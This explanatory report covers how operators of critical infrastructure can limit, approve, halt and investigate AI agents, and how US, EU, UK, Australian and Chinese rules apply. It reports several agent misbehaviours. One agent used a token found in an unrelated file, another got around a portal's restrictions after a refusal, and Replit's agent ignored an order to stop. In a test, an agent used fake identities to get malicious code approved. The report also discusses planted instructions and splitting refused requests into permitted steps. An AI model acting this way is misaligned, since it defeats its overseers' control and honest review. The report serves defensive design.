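Suppose also that the agent stops one real intrusion a year, which would have cost €500,000. These figures are assumptions, chosen to show how the balance changes with the cost of a mistake.

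| Mistaken action | Cost of one mistake | Cost per year | Worth automating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks an employee out for an hour | €200 | €7,300 | Yes |
| Disconnects a billing server for a morning | €10,000 | €365,000 | Narrowly |
| Stops a water treatment process | €50,000 | €1,825,000 | No |

The agent is equally accurate in all three rows. At these rates, automation pays only if a mistake costs less than about €13,700. A more accurate agent or more frequent attacks would raise that limit, so the growth in attacks that CISA and the NCSC describe strengthens the case for automation. But the calculation leaves out injuries, and an attacker could worsen the error rate by setting off false alarms until the agent disconnects something important.

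Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supports faster automated defence, but he says the wrong defensive action in industrial and medical systems "can be as disruptive as the attack itself", according to Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*. He sees the best opportunities in work such as finding exposed systems and sorting alerts.

Much of that work needs only level 2 access. Elastic found that two-thirds of security teams lose a full day each week combining data from separate tools. In the three-hour example, an agent that gathered the evidence could cut the investigation from 30 minutes to five, giving the engineer another 25 minutes, even if it could not disconnect anything. It would help less against an attack that takes eight minutes in total.

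### Starting with actions that can do little harm

The NCSC proposes that defenders estimate the risk of each defensive action and automate the safest first. The safest actions often involve advising a person rather than changing a system. The six agencies similarly advise starting with low-risk tasks, but the NCSC's approach applies to individual actions, so the same agent could block an unknown address by itself but have to ask before disconnecting a server.

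It is hard to know in advance whether an action is safe. Blocking unfamiliar connections, for example, could cut off a contractor who maintains the pumps. Chismon wants researchers to find ways of proving beforehand that an action is safe. AI might analyse traffic records and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route its customers use to connect, or examine a program and establish every network connection the program could make. With that proof, an operator could automatically block everything else without losing legitimate traffic.

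Such a proof would be easier to get for a controller that exchanges the same few messages every day than for an office computer. OT networks may therefore suit some automatic blocking better than their reputation suggests, provided that the traffic record includes rare events. If engineers use a connection only during floods, a record from a year without floods would not include it, and an agent might block it when a flood came.

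The UK government is planning a national system of defensive agents under the name Cyber Shield. Some agents would search for weaknesses and others would respond to attacks as they happen. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asks what would happen to the weaknesses the agents find, since finding them helps only if somebody fixes them. A utility with one IT person could be unable to keep up with the repairs.

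The companies that call for automated defence have not shown how well it works. Harmon, Ferguson and Roy Katmor, whose company Orchid Security sells identity software, all cite the speed of attacks, but none says how often a defensive agent stops intruders or disconnects the wrong system. Darren Guccione, who runs the password-management company Keeper Security, is more sceptical and warns against putting defensive AI on "a broken foundation". The NCSC expects agents to become the best defence eventually, but says the programmes will take time to mature and tells organisations to secure their existing systems in the meantime.

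## Limiting, approving, stopping and investigating an agent's actions

An operator can limit what an agent may do, require approval for some of its actions, reverse its mistakes and keep records for investigators. Each control deals with a different failure, so the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several overlapping controls.

A firewall change at the hypothetical water company shows how the layers work together. A level 4 agent is trying to give a supplier's program access to the historian database. The program needs to reach only one server, but the agent proposes opening a range of 256 addresses that also includes several controllers.

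### The agent's own identity and a short-lived credential

The agent has to prove its identity before the firewall accepts a command. The six agencies recommend giving every agent its own identity and cryptographic keys and listing it in a register. Other systems then refuse any agent or key that is missing from the register. Staff should also compare the register with the agents that are running, which can reveal any installed without permission.

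When agents share keys, it is hard to tell which one acted. Giving each agent a separate identity avoids this problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* adds that each agent needs a named owner and a record of who approved it. But identifying an agent correctly does not protect against a bad request from it. The firewall would still recognize an agent that had misread a support ticket or followed text that an attacker had planted in one.

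The agent also needs a credential, such as a token, that permits the change. The agencies recommend issuing credentials for privileged actions just in time and letting them expire when the job is complete. If an agent makes three firewall changes a week and each credential lasts ten minutes, its credentials are valid for 26 hours a year, compared with 8,760 for a permanent key. The token that the PocketOS agent found in an unrelated file would have been useless if it had expired after the task it was created for.

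An attacker who controls the agent can get around a credential's short validity by having the agent request a new one. Short validity also doesn't prevent the water company's mistake, because opening 256 addresses takes seconds.

### A permission check at each call

The agencies want software outside the model to check the agent's authorisation for every request. For a firewall change, the software might look for an open support ticket and compare the request with fixed limits. The water company could let the agent open only one address at a time, and none in the control network. Either limit would block the proposal. Checking every request also prevents the agent from relying on a permission that was appropriate only at start-up.

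Infosecurity Magazine recommends recording each decision with the version of the rules in force, the information the software considered and any human approval. Investigators can then tell whether the rules were wrong or the software failed to apply them.

A permission check can miss harm that builds up over several permitted steps. After the software refuses the range of 256, the agent could request the same addresses one at a time, and each request would satisfy the first limit. This is a realistic concern because the OpenAI agent in the Medicare case found a way around the portal's restrictions after a refusal. A daily cap on new addresses would catch this, and the ban on control-network addresses would still protect the controllers. Neither would catch a mistaken change that the rules permit, such as opening the historian to the wrong supplier.

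### Who decides which actions need approval

The six agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a person has to approve an action. If the agent decided, the same error could lead it to propose a bad change and to judge that change safe. For example, an agent that wrongly believes all 256 addresses belong to the historian would also think that opening the whole range was routine. An attacker who can plant an instruction to open the range can just as easily add that the change needs no approval.

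The operator therefore writes the list of actions in advance, and software enforces it. The agencies' examples are resetting systems, deleting critical records and "network egress" (traffic leaving the network). The water company's change would let a supplier take data out, so it belongs on the list. The agencies also want software to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

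Elsewhere they advise that agents stop and consult a person when a situation is uncertain, which seems to let the agent decide when it needs approval after all. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the agent can ask for extra approvals but can never waive a required one.

The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and having a person also approve those with high stakes. Approval by several agents adds little if they run on the same model and make the same mistakes.

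### What approval costs

Suppose the company's agents take 2,000 actions a day and a person needs one minute to review each:

2,000 × 1 minute = 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours

Reviewing all 2,000 actions at one minute each would take more than four people working eight hours each without a break. If only the riskiest 5% need human approval, one engineer can review those 100 actions in 100 minutes.

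The saving depends on ranking the actions accurately by risk. Suppose 10 of the 2,000 actions are harmful and 8 of those are among the riskiest 5%. If reviewers catch 90% of the harmful actions they see, they will stop 7.2 a day on average. The other 2.8 will get through, including 2 that no reviewer saw. Staff who reviewed all 2,000 actions would have to catch more than 72% of the harmful ones to do better, and only one in 200 of the actions they saw would be harmful, compared with one in 12.5 on the shorter list. Reviewing fewer actions could therefore stop more of the harmful ones if long, mostly uneventful lists make people less attentive.

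One minute is also optimistic for a firewall change, because an engineer has to compare the address range with a network plan to discover that it includes controllers. At ten minutes each, the 100 approvals take almost 17 hours. The company could reduce that time by approving a narrow type of change in advance, such as one named supplier reaching one named server for 30 days, and having the permission check enforce those terms. A person would then review only changes outside them.

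### How well people review an agent's proposals

Evidence of how often companies use human approval is better than evidence of how well it works. The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents*. When an agent acts outside its job, 38% said they wait for a person to approve the action, 11% block the agent automatically, and 24% only log what it does. The survey was not specific to infrastructure operators, and it does not show how many of the approvals were correct.

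The six agencies cite no measurement of reviewers' accuracy either. People tend to accept suggestions from a machine that is usually right, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias and have documented among pilots and clinicians. An engineer who has approved 199 sound proposals in a row may well look less closely at the next one.

An agent may also try to influence the reviewer. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer to approve the code, Infosecurity Magazine reported. One test doesn't show how common such behaviour is, but it is a reason not to assume that the reviewer receives an honest description.

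For the firewall change, the engineer should therefore see the exact command and a list of the equipment it exposes. The agent's summary, "give supplier access to historian", would be accurate but would leave out the controllers. The software must also ensure that the command it runs is the one the engineer approved. The agencies recommend cryptographic signatures for this, because they reveal any later change to the command.

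The agencies advise testing whether agents can get past human approval, as well as past filters and monitors. An operator could test human approval by mixing harmless but deliberately wrong proposals in with the ones staff review. Even if staff catch every error in a test with 20 planted proposals, their true miss rate could be as high as about 14%, so the operator would need to repeat the test many times.

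### Undoing the change

Suppose the engineer overlooks the controllers and approves the change. If the software saved the old rules first, it can restore them. It can also do this automatically if nobody confirms within, say, 15 minutes that the new rules work, as some network equipment already does. Unlike the PocketOS backups, the saved copy has to be stored where the agent can't delete it.

Restoring the rules closes the opening but does not undo any changes made through it. If an intruder altered a controller's program in those 15 minutes, the altered program remains. An engineer could also wrongly confirm the new rules after testing only the supplier's program, which would work perfectly with all 256 addresses open.

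The agencies also recommend keeping earlier versions of the agent so that an operator can return to one that behaved well. If a recent edit to the agent's instructions caused the bad proposal, restoring the old instructions makes another such proposal less likely but leaves the firewall open. The operator may also be unable to restore an earlier language model if the supplier has withdrawn it.

### A log the agent cannot edit

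The firewall should record the change itself and send the record to a system where the agent has no permission to write. The agencies recommend isolating agents from logs in this way, which would have prevented the deletion in their software-update example. The operator can then compare the firewall's record with the agent's report. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that an agent's account of itself is a claim and not evidence.

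A protected log makes a harmful action hard to conceal but does not prevent it, and it helps only if somebody checks it in time. The UK institute's monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff contained the incident within an hour. But when one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, nobody detected it for 72 days, according to TechRadar. Google took roughly four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model. An organisation that kept its logs for only 60 days would have lost the relevant entries in both cases.

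### Why investigation is hard

If the water company discovers the open range a month later, its investigators will need to know what the agent read, what it did and why. An expert who spoke to Utility Dive thought most utilities could not reconstruct this. Wilden also reported that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use of AI at utilities, so better records might increase deployment as well as make investigations easier.

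The agent's actions are the easiest part to establish, because the firewall's log shows them. To establish what it read, the company needs a record of each document and message the agent retrieved, and when. A link to the current version of a document isn't enough, because the document may have changed since then.

Logs of an agent's work are also long and repetitive. In each cycle, the software running the model typically sends it all the text so far, plus the latest result. If a job takes 40 cycles and each adds 500 words, a log of everything the model received contains 410,000 words, and all but 20,000 of them are repeats. Storing only what each cycle adds avoids most of this repetition. But some software shortens or drops older text to make room, and then the log also has to show which text the model no longer received.

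Delegation makes the cause harder to find. Suppose three agents handled the supplier's request:

1. A support agent summarised the ticket as "supplier needs access to historian systems".
2. A planning agent turned this into a task, "open the historian's part of the network".
3. The network agent looked up that part of the network and found 256 addresses.

Each agent followed its instructions reasonably, and the firewall's log lists only the network agent. The six agencies warn that short, separate logs can hide how a decision was reached in this way. They recommend a single audit log for all exchanges between agents and a record of every permission that one agent passes to another. A tool that works outside the monitored systems can still leave a gap in these records.

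Running the agent again may not settle the matter, because identical prompts can produce different actions. If the agent proposes the wide range once in 200 runs, there is a 78% chance that 50 repeat runs will all look normal:

0.995^50 ≈ 0.78

Failure to reproduce an error is weak evidence that the agent was not at fault. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) attributes the difficulty of reproducing errors to data, configurations and policies as well as to the variability of models. All of these can change within a month, so investigators may be testing a different system from the one that made the mistake.

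Even a complete reconstruction may not settle who is responsible. The engineer approved the change, a manager decided what the engineer would see, and a supplier provided the model. The agencies tell organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly and to define in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. Blaming the engineer is reasonable only if the company gave them enough time and information to find the controllers in the list.

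### The ten practices of October 2026

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the October guidance on test environments, also sets out how to handle an incident from start to finish. Its ten voluntary practices are grouped into five stages. The table gives the main steps in each stage, based on the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

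| Stage | Practice | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Restrict access and network connections, and build ways to stop agents quickly |
| Prepare | 2. Staff readiness | Set severity scores, run drills, accept reports from outsiders and assess risks before each start |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Define each agent's boundaries and watch the model, its software, its computer and the network |
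| Detect | 4. Checks on the monitors | Attack the monitors in tests and keep agents away from them |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserve models, logs and refused requests, and have people verify key facts |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected runs, pause similar agents, revoke credentials and rebuild damaged systems |
| Recover | 7. Containment before restart | Rebuild from verified copies, test every control and record the remaining risk |
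| Report | 8. Affected parties | Tell the owners of compromised systems and share timelines and transcripts |
| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal duties, then volunteer details of incidents and near-misses |
| Report | 10. The public | Publish details where appropriate |

The practices concern "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. (SI stands for super intelligence, the term US agencies must now use.) NIST, NSA and CISA mention agents that move physical equipment or make payments without authorisation, so an incident need not be a computer break-in.

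The word "uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker caused. If the water company's agent opened the range through its own misreading, the company may have had a control incident. If the agent followed an instruction hidden in the supplier's ticket, the three agencies would count the action as instructed, and the company would treat it as an ordinary cyber security incident. Staff might well not know on the first day which had happened. Either way, they would need to close the range and preserve the evidence, so the distinction matters more for later reports than for the first response.

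The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision, though they "may also apply to deployers". A water company could follow most of the preparation and shutdown advice, but it would need its supplier's cooperation to preserve a model it only rents. It could more easily replay an incident by sending the recorded request for 256 addresses to its improved permission check and confirming that the software refuses it. This test works even if the model never repeats the request.

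The Mitiga co-founder argues in TechRadar that the document serves AI developers better than the organisations their agents have harmed. Four developers disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, he writes, while his own tally suggests more than 80. About half of the incidents reached outside parties, none of which was training or testing an agent at the time. He also points out that the list of things to monitor omits identity systems, which record the accounts and tokens an agent uses in an operator's network.

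Mitiga sells security services, and the second objection is somewhat overstated, since the practices do call for managing credentials before an incident and revoking them afterwards. But the criticism about monitoring is useful to an operator, because a utility that rents an agent can always monitor its own login records, even if it can never inspect the model or the supplier's software.

The six agencies' May guidance, which CISA and the NSA helped to write, had already informed designers and deployers about the risks of agents, although the National Law Review article calls the October practices the first government effort to do so. The October practices add much more detail about what to do after something goes wrong.

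### Halting an agent without halting the service

To halt its network agent, the water company has to stop the surrounding software from carrying out the model's requests. Telling the agent to stop isn't enough, as Lemkin found with Replit's agent. Staff then revoke the agent's credentials, in case another copy or a scheduled job is still running, and stop any other agents it started. They also have to check for half-finished work. If the agent had deleted an old firewall rule but not yet added its replacement, halting it would leave the firewall without either rule.

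Whether the service continues after an agent is stopped depends mainly on how the company designed it. A conventional firewall filters traffic according to its stored rules and keeps working without the agent. If the agent had to judge each connection as it arrived, stopping it would mean either blocking all traffic or letting everything through. An operator can avoid this choice by using agents only to adjust conventional equipment that can run without them.

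A halt can also be partial. The six agencies recommend "graceful degradation", in which a system keeps some functions when others fail. The company could withdraw the agent's permission to change the firewall but let it keep reading logs and advising staff, which would move it from level 4 to level 2. A partial halt suits an agent that makes mistakes better than one an attacker may control, because false advice can also do harm.

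A company needs to know how far a problem has spread before it can stop only the affected parts of a system. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that organisations that can't tell what an AI incident has affected may suspend entire systems unnecessarily. Separate agent identities and good logs therefore help keep a service running, as well as helping investigators. NIST, NSA and CISA still advise pausing agents similar to the faulty one, since they may share the fault. A company that uses one model in many roles should therefore expect to pause several agents at once.

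Employees then have to do the agents' work. If each of the 2,000 daily actions takes an employee five minutes, doing them all takes about 167 hours of labour a day, or 21 eight-hour shifts. If only 100 are essential, those take 8 hours and 20 minutes, or about one shift. The company has to identify those 100 in advance and make sure staff still know how to do them. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) cites a similar aim in US policy, which calls for planning that minimises the effect on critical services when AI systems fail.

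Some shutdowns should be automatic. The October practices call for shutdown policies that cover misbehaviour, control failures and monitoring outages, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Stopping an agent whenever its monitor fails prevents it from working unobserved, but it also means that a fault in the monitor, or an attack on it, can stop a healthy agent. That is acceptable for the firewall agent, because the firewall keeps running without it, but it would be dangerous for an agent that the water supply depended on.

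### Which controls have been tested

Only some of these controls have been tested with agents. For most of the others, operators rely on long experience with ordinary software and on specialists' judgement.

| Control | Best available evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules on proposals | Blocked 12 of 20 unacceptable proposals in a simulated chemical plant | Test |
| Safeguards against planted instructions | Cut successful attacks on a browser agent from 8.0% to 1.4% | Developer's own test |
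| Monitoring | Staff contained one incident within an hour | Single case |
| Human approval | 38% of surveyed professionals wait for it when an agent exceeds its job | Survey of use, not accuracy |
| Separate identities, short-lived credentials and protected logs | Long use in ordinary computer security | Experience and expert judgement |
| The ten October practices | Government testers' experience and feedback from a NIST consortium | Expert judgement |

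The last entry draws on ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Practising specialists mostly recommend the same familiar measures. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Aaron Beardslee of the security company Securonix says he lets his agents connect only to specific destinations. Meghan Hollis, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, advises testing agents in an isolated environment built with firewall rules and separate networks, and says, "We've been doing this for decades."

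That experience is good evidence that the mechanisms work. The water company can confirm that an expired credential fails, or that the firewall rejects a forbidden address, without knowing anything about language models. The experience is weaker evidence that the rules cover everything an agent might try. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, whereas an employee who noticed the same misconfiguration might never exploit it.

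The six agencies warn that existing tests of agents are sensitive to small changes in wording, vary between scenarios and capture only part of real conditions. A permission check that stops an agent in one test could fail when the request takes a different form. Operators can reduce this uncertainty by having both people and AI attack their own controls. The October practices allow AI to do this only where an agent that goes beyond its task could not harm critical systems, so the water company would need a test network with no connection to its pumps.

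## Binding rules and voluntary standards

An operator that lets several agents share one account, or keeps no record of what they do, is acting against the six agencies' advice and may also be breaking the law, depending on its sector and country. Older rules on access, system changes and incident reports apply to whatever software an operator runs, although no binding rule for infrastructure operators in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or Australia appears to name AI agents.

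### How US grid standards would apply to an agent

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. According to an opinion post on Energy Central, almost all of the cyber security standards, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, predate generative AI and neither allow nor forbid it. The post adds that utilities still can't use AI wherever they want.

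The CIP standards mainly protect computers whose loss or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. An agent that can open breakers has access to such a computer. Duke Energy's agents, which prepare studies of future connections, probably don't have that access, although other CIP requirements protect sensitive information about control systems.

Suppose a transmission company wants a level 4 agent to manage the firewall around a control centre. Several standards would apply.

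| Standard | What it requires | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-004 | Authorise access according to need and review it regularly | Someone has to justify the agent's permissions |
| CIP-005 | Allow only network traffic that has a documented reason | The company could hardly justify opening 256 addresses to reach one server |
| CIP-007 | Control accounts and log security events | The company has to know which accounts the agent uses |
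| CIP-010 | Authorise and document changes to a system's configuration | Installing the agent on a protected system is such a change |
| CIP-013 | Assess suppliers' security risks when buying | The company has to examine the agent's vendor |

Some of these rules assume that the user is a person. Under CIP-004, people need security training and a background check covering seven years before they get access. An agent can have neither, so the company would have to apply those requirements to the staff who control it. CIP-005 requires multi-factor login for remote access by a person but not for communication between two systems. A vendor's cloud-based agent may do a remote engineer's job, yet the company could argue that the agent's connection is between two systems. The company would still need a way to detect and cut off either kind of vendor connection.

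### What NERC and FERC have said about AI

Neither body appears to have issued a binding rule on AI in real-time operations. NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* focused on how AI could support grid reliability. The comments answered a US Department of Energy request made under an executive order of October 2023, so readers can learn little from them about NERC's view of today's agents.

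An existing staffing standard probably restricts agents in control rooms more than any statement about AI does. NERC requires certified people in the positions that carry out reliability tasks in real time. An agent cannot hold a certificate, so a utility could not replace its control-room staff with one. But software may act under the staff's authority, as the automatic controls that adjust generators already do, so the standard wouldn't necessarily stop a utility from letting an agent send commands while staff supervised.

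FERC's recent orders deal with other subjects. On 19 March 2026 it approved 11 modified CIP standards on virtualisation. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) explains that virtualisation lets one physical computer run several virtual ones. The standards are indirectly relevant to AI agents because companies often run agents on virtual computers. FERC also addressed concerns about the phrase "per system capability", which would have let companies decide for themselves when an exception applied. Such a broad exception could have excused a company from logging an agent's actions if its software kept poor logs.

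On the same day, FERC (2026) approved new baseline controls for "low-impact" grid systems, those whose individual failure would do the least damage. FERC was concerned that attackers could disrupt the grid by hitting many of these systems at once. A fault in an AI agent that many small power plants use could have a similar effect without an attacker.

In July, FERC ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for data centres and other "computational loads" (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026, *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*). The order treats data centres as large customers that can disturb the grid, and does not cover AI that operates it. But FERC could order a standard for AI agents in the same way, without waiting for NERC to propose one or for Congress to pass a law. FERC (2026) notes that it can set a deadline when it orders a new standard.

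### US hospitals and water utilities

The security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, fits agents better than the CIP standards do. It requires hospitals to allow only "persons or software programs" with access rights to use electronic patient records. A hospital therefore has to decide what an agent may access, just as it does for a nurse. It also has to record activity in systems that hold patient data, and it needs a contract with any supplier that handles the data on its behalf. But the rule protects health information, so it would not cover an agent that controlled a hospital's ventilation without accessing patient records.

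Water utilities have fewer binding duties than transmission companies. Federal law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess risks to their systems, including computers, prepare an emergency plan, and review both every five years. Between reviews, a utility could install an agent, change its supplier and give it new permissions. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check water utilities' cyber security during routine inspections, but it withdrew the instruction after several states and water associations challenged it in court. The hypothetical water company could therefore install its firewall agent with much less legal scrutiny than a transmission company.

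### When the EU treats infrastructure AI as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system broadly enough to include agents, though it does not name them. Apart from outright bans, its strictest rules apply to systems it classifies as "high-risk". These include AI meant to serve as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the European Commission's draft guidelines also require that the operator's government has designated it a "critical entity". The same agent could therefore be high-risk at a designated water company but not at a smaller one without that designation.

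An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 sets out what qualifies as a "safety component", according to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger any of these. Systems used only for convenience, efficiency or performance don't qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

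The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives examples on both sides of the line.

| AI system | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights to match traffic | Yes | Directly affects road safety |
| Measures pressure in water pipes | Yes | Acts as a safety component in the supply of drinking water |
| Detects anomalies that guide decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | Yes | Supports critical functions |
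| Predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance | No | Separate safety systems keep working |
| Watches a grid's networks for intruders | No | Serves only cyber security |
| Forecasts imbalances between electricity supply and demand | No | Has no direct link to potential harm |

By analogy, the water company's repair agent would probably not be high-risk as long as independent alarms and interlocks protected the pumps. An agent that only changed firewall rules for security reasons would probably not be high-risk either, even at level 4. An agent that controlled the disinfectant dose probably would be, because a mistake could make people ill. Classification depends on an agent's purpose and the consequences of its failure, so it doesn't follow the five access levels. A level 2 agent whose advice guides a grid shutdown could be high-risk even if a level 4 agent that edits firewall rules is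 not.

Some of the examples are hard to reconcile. The Service Desk accepts that a faulty forecast of grid imbalances could affect grid stability and lead to malfunctions in the electricity supply, but it excludes the forecasting system. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by another law firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, interprets the test of consequences more broadly, so that it can include systems that seem unrelated to safety. The European Commission (2026) states in its draft that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, so an operator that relied on an example could still lose in court.

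### The delay until December 2027

The high-risk duties for infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their supervisory arrangements (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). For AI built into regulated products, such as lifts, the high-risk duties apply from 2 August 2028.

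Once the duties apply, the supplier of a high-risk agent will have to manage its risks, document how it works, build in logging and design it so that a person can override or stop it. The operator will have to keep the logs it controls for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee the agent.

The postponement could have a lasting effect because high-risk systems already in use on 2 December 2027 are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. A private water company that installed an agent to control disinfectant in November 2027 could run it for years without the duties that would apply if the agent were installed a month later. This gives operators an incentive to install agents early and may discourage improvements that would count as a significant change. Replacing the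 language model would probably be such a change if it altered how the agent made decisions, but minor updates are harder to judge.

Operators that use AI must already take measures to improve their staff's understanding of it, whatever the level of risk. The July amendment softened this duty by clarifying that operators need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

National authorities will supervise AI used as a safety component in infrastructure. The EU's central AI Office alone supervises many systems whose developer also made the underlying model, but the amendment excludes infrastructure from its remit. A supplier that sells the same agent in several countries could therefore face different interpretations of the rules.

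### What NIS2 already requires

NIS2, the EU's main cyber security directive, doesn't mention agents but covers most of the operators that would use them. It applies to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors including energy, transport, banking, health, water and digital infrastructure. These organisations must manage risks to their networks, control access, check the security of their suppliers and plan how to keep services running during an incident. Senior managers must approve these measures and can be liable for breaches. For "essential" organisations, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

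Under these duties, the water company would have to justify its firewall agent's access, examine the agent's supplier and plan for the agent's failure. NIS2 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures but does not specify whether a person has to approve each firewall change. The details also vary by country, because NIS2 is a directive that each country has to write into national law.

### Other countries and financial supervision

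The United Kingdom relies on similar general duties. Its 2018 network security regulations require operators of essential services to take appropriate and proportionate measures against risks to their systems. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend such duties to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. Covering these IT companies matters for agents because a supplier that runs an agent for a utility can have as much access as the utility's own staff.

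Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act requires many operators to have a written programme for managing risks from cyber attacks, staff, suppliers and physical hazards, and their boards must approve an annual report on it. An AI agent would fall under at least two of these risk categories.

Among financial supervisors, FINRA, which oversees securities brokers in the United States, has made the clearest statement on agents. In its oversight report for 2026, it warns brokers about agents that act without human approval, exceed their intended authority or make decisions that are hard to trace. The report creates no new legal requirements. FINRA says its existing rules apply to AI as they do to other technology, so a broker that lets an agent deal with customers must still supervise the agent.

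### Whether an operator has to report an agent's mistake

Incident rules differ in how they treat accidents because some are written for attacks. The table compares what would happen under each rule if an operator's own agent disrupted a service by mistake.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Does an agent's own mistake count? |
|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP-008 | One hour for the most serious incidents | Only if the event looks malicious or suspicious |
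| EU NIS2 | 24 hours | Yes, if the disruption is severe |
| UK regulations of 2018 | 72 hours | Yes, if it significantly affects the service |
| Australian infrastructure law | 12 hours for critical incidents | Perhaps, because the definition centres on unauthorised actions |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Two days for serious, irreversible disruption of infrastructure | Yes, if the agent is high-risk |

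These deadlines generally start when the organisation becomes aware of the incident or recognises how serious it is. An operator that mistakes an agent's error for a routine fault may never report it, so regulators could receive few reports even if such errors were common. Under NERC's definition, if two utilities suffered the same outage, one caused by an intruder and the other by the utility's own agent, only the first would clearly have to file a cyber security report. Other grid rules require utilities to report large power failures, but the reports need not identify an agent as the cause.

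### China's restrictions on OpenClaw

China took a more direct approach in March 2026, sending notices that warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office computers, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). OpenClaw is the program that booked gym classes in the Australian case. Some organisations told staff to report existing installations so that security teams could check and possibly remove them. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) adds that some employees could not install it even on personal phones that used the company's network.

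The evidence for these notices is weaker than the number of news reports suggests. Most of the reports repeat Bloomberg's account, which relied on unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to Parashuraman (2026) in *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*. The published parts of the response were advisory. China's industrial cyber security response team had warned on 5 February that poorly configured installations could expose organisations to attack, according to *China's OpenClaw AI Boom Turns Into a Security Crackdown* by NTD, an outlet strongly critical of the Chinese government. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database then issued security guidelines. The word "bans" in its headline overstates the warning the article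 describes.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the restrictions followed the first official warning by about five weeks, much faster than a legislature could have acted. The state could move quickly because it owns the companies. The instruction to report existing installations would also have helped organisations find agents that staff had installed without approval. But the notices covered only OpenClaw, so a bank could comply by removing it and then give another agent the same permissions, whereas a rule about permissions would apply to both agents.

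### NIST's work on standards for agents

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. NIST wants the United States to lead in international standards bodies, supports open protocols for agents and plans research on their security and identity. The initiative began with consultations on agent security (responses due by 9 March) and agent identity (due by 2 April).

The work on identity is the most useful part for operators. NIST's cyber security centre published a concept paper on how organisations should identify software and AI agents and authorise what they do, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A shared method could help with the CIP-004 difficulty by giving a utility and its auditor a common way to record which agent has access and who granted it. However, a concept paper is an early step and does not set a standard.

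NIST also planned listening sessions on what prevents organisations from adopting AI, with a focus on agents. Pillsbury lists finance, health care and education as the sectors involved. Energy, water and transport are not on the list, although an agent could most easily affect physical equipment in those sectors.

NIST's standards are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes them compulsory. But when a rule requires "appropriate" security, a court or regulator may look at published standards, even voluntary ones, to decide what a careful operator would have done.

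### The case for new binding rules

Operators that face no legal requirement vary widely in how carefully they control AI. Few of Takepoint's respondents had mapped which AI-driven decisions could affect their equipment, although the OT principles include understanding such risks. Some of the rest may have had no AI that could affect equipment, but the result suggests that many companies skip even an inexpensive first step when it is voluntary.

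A stronger argument for binding rules is that an operator weighs the cost of a control against its own losses, but most of the harm from an outage can fall on its customers. Suppose a control costs €200,000 a year and lowers the annual chance of a serious outage from 2% to 1%. An outage would cost the operator €5 million and its customers €50 million.

Average saving to the company: 0.01 × €5 million = €50,000 a year

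Average saving to everyone: 0.01 × €55 million = €550,000 a year

The control is worth far more than it costs, but the company would lose money by adopting it voluntarily. A legal requirement would change the company's incentives, as would liability for customers' losses or a regulator's decision to let the company recover the cost through its prices. Better guidance would not, because the company already understands the risk correctly.

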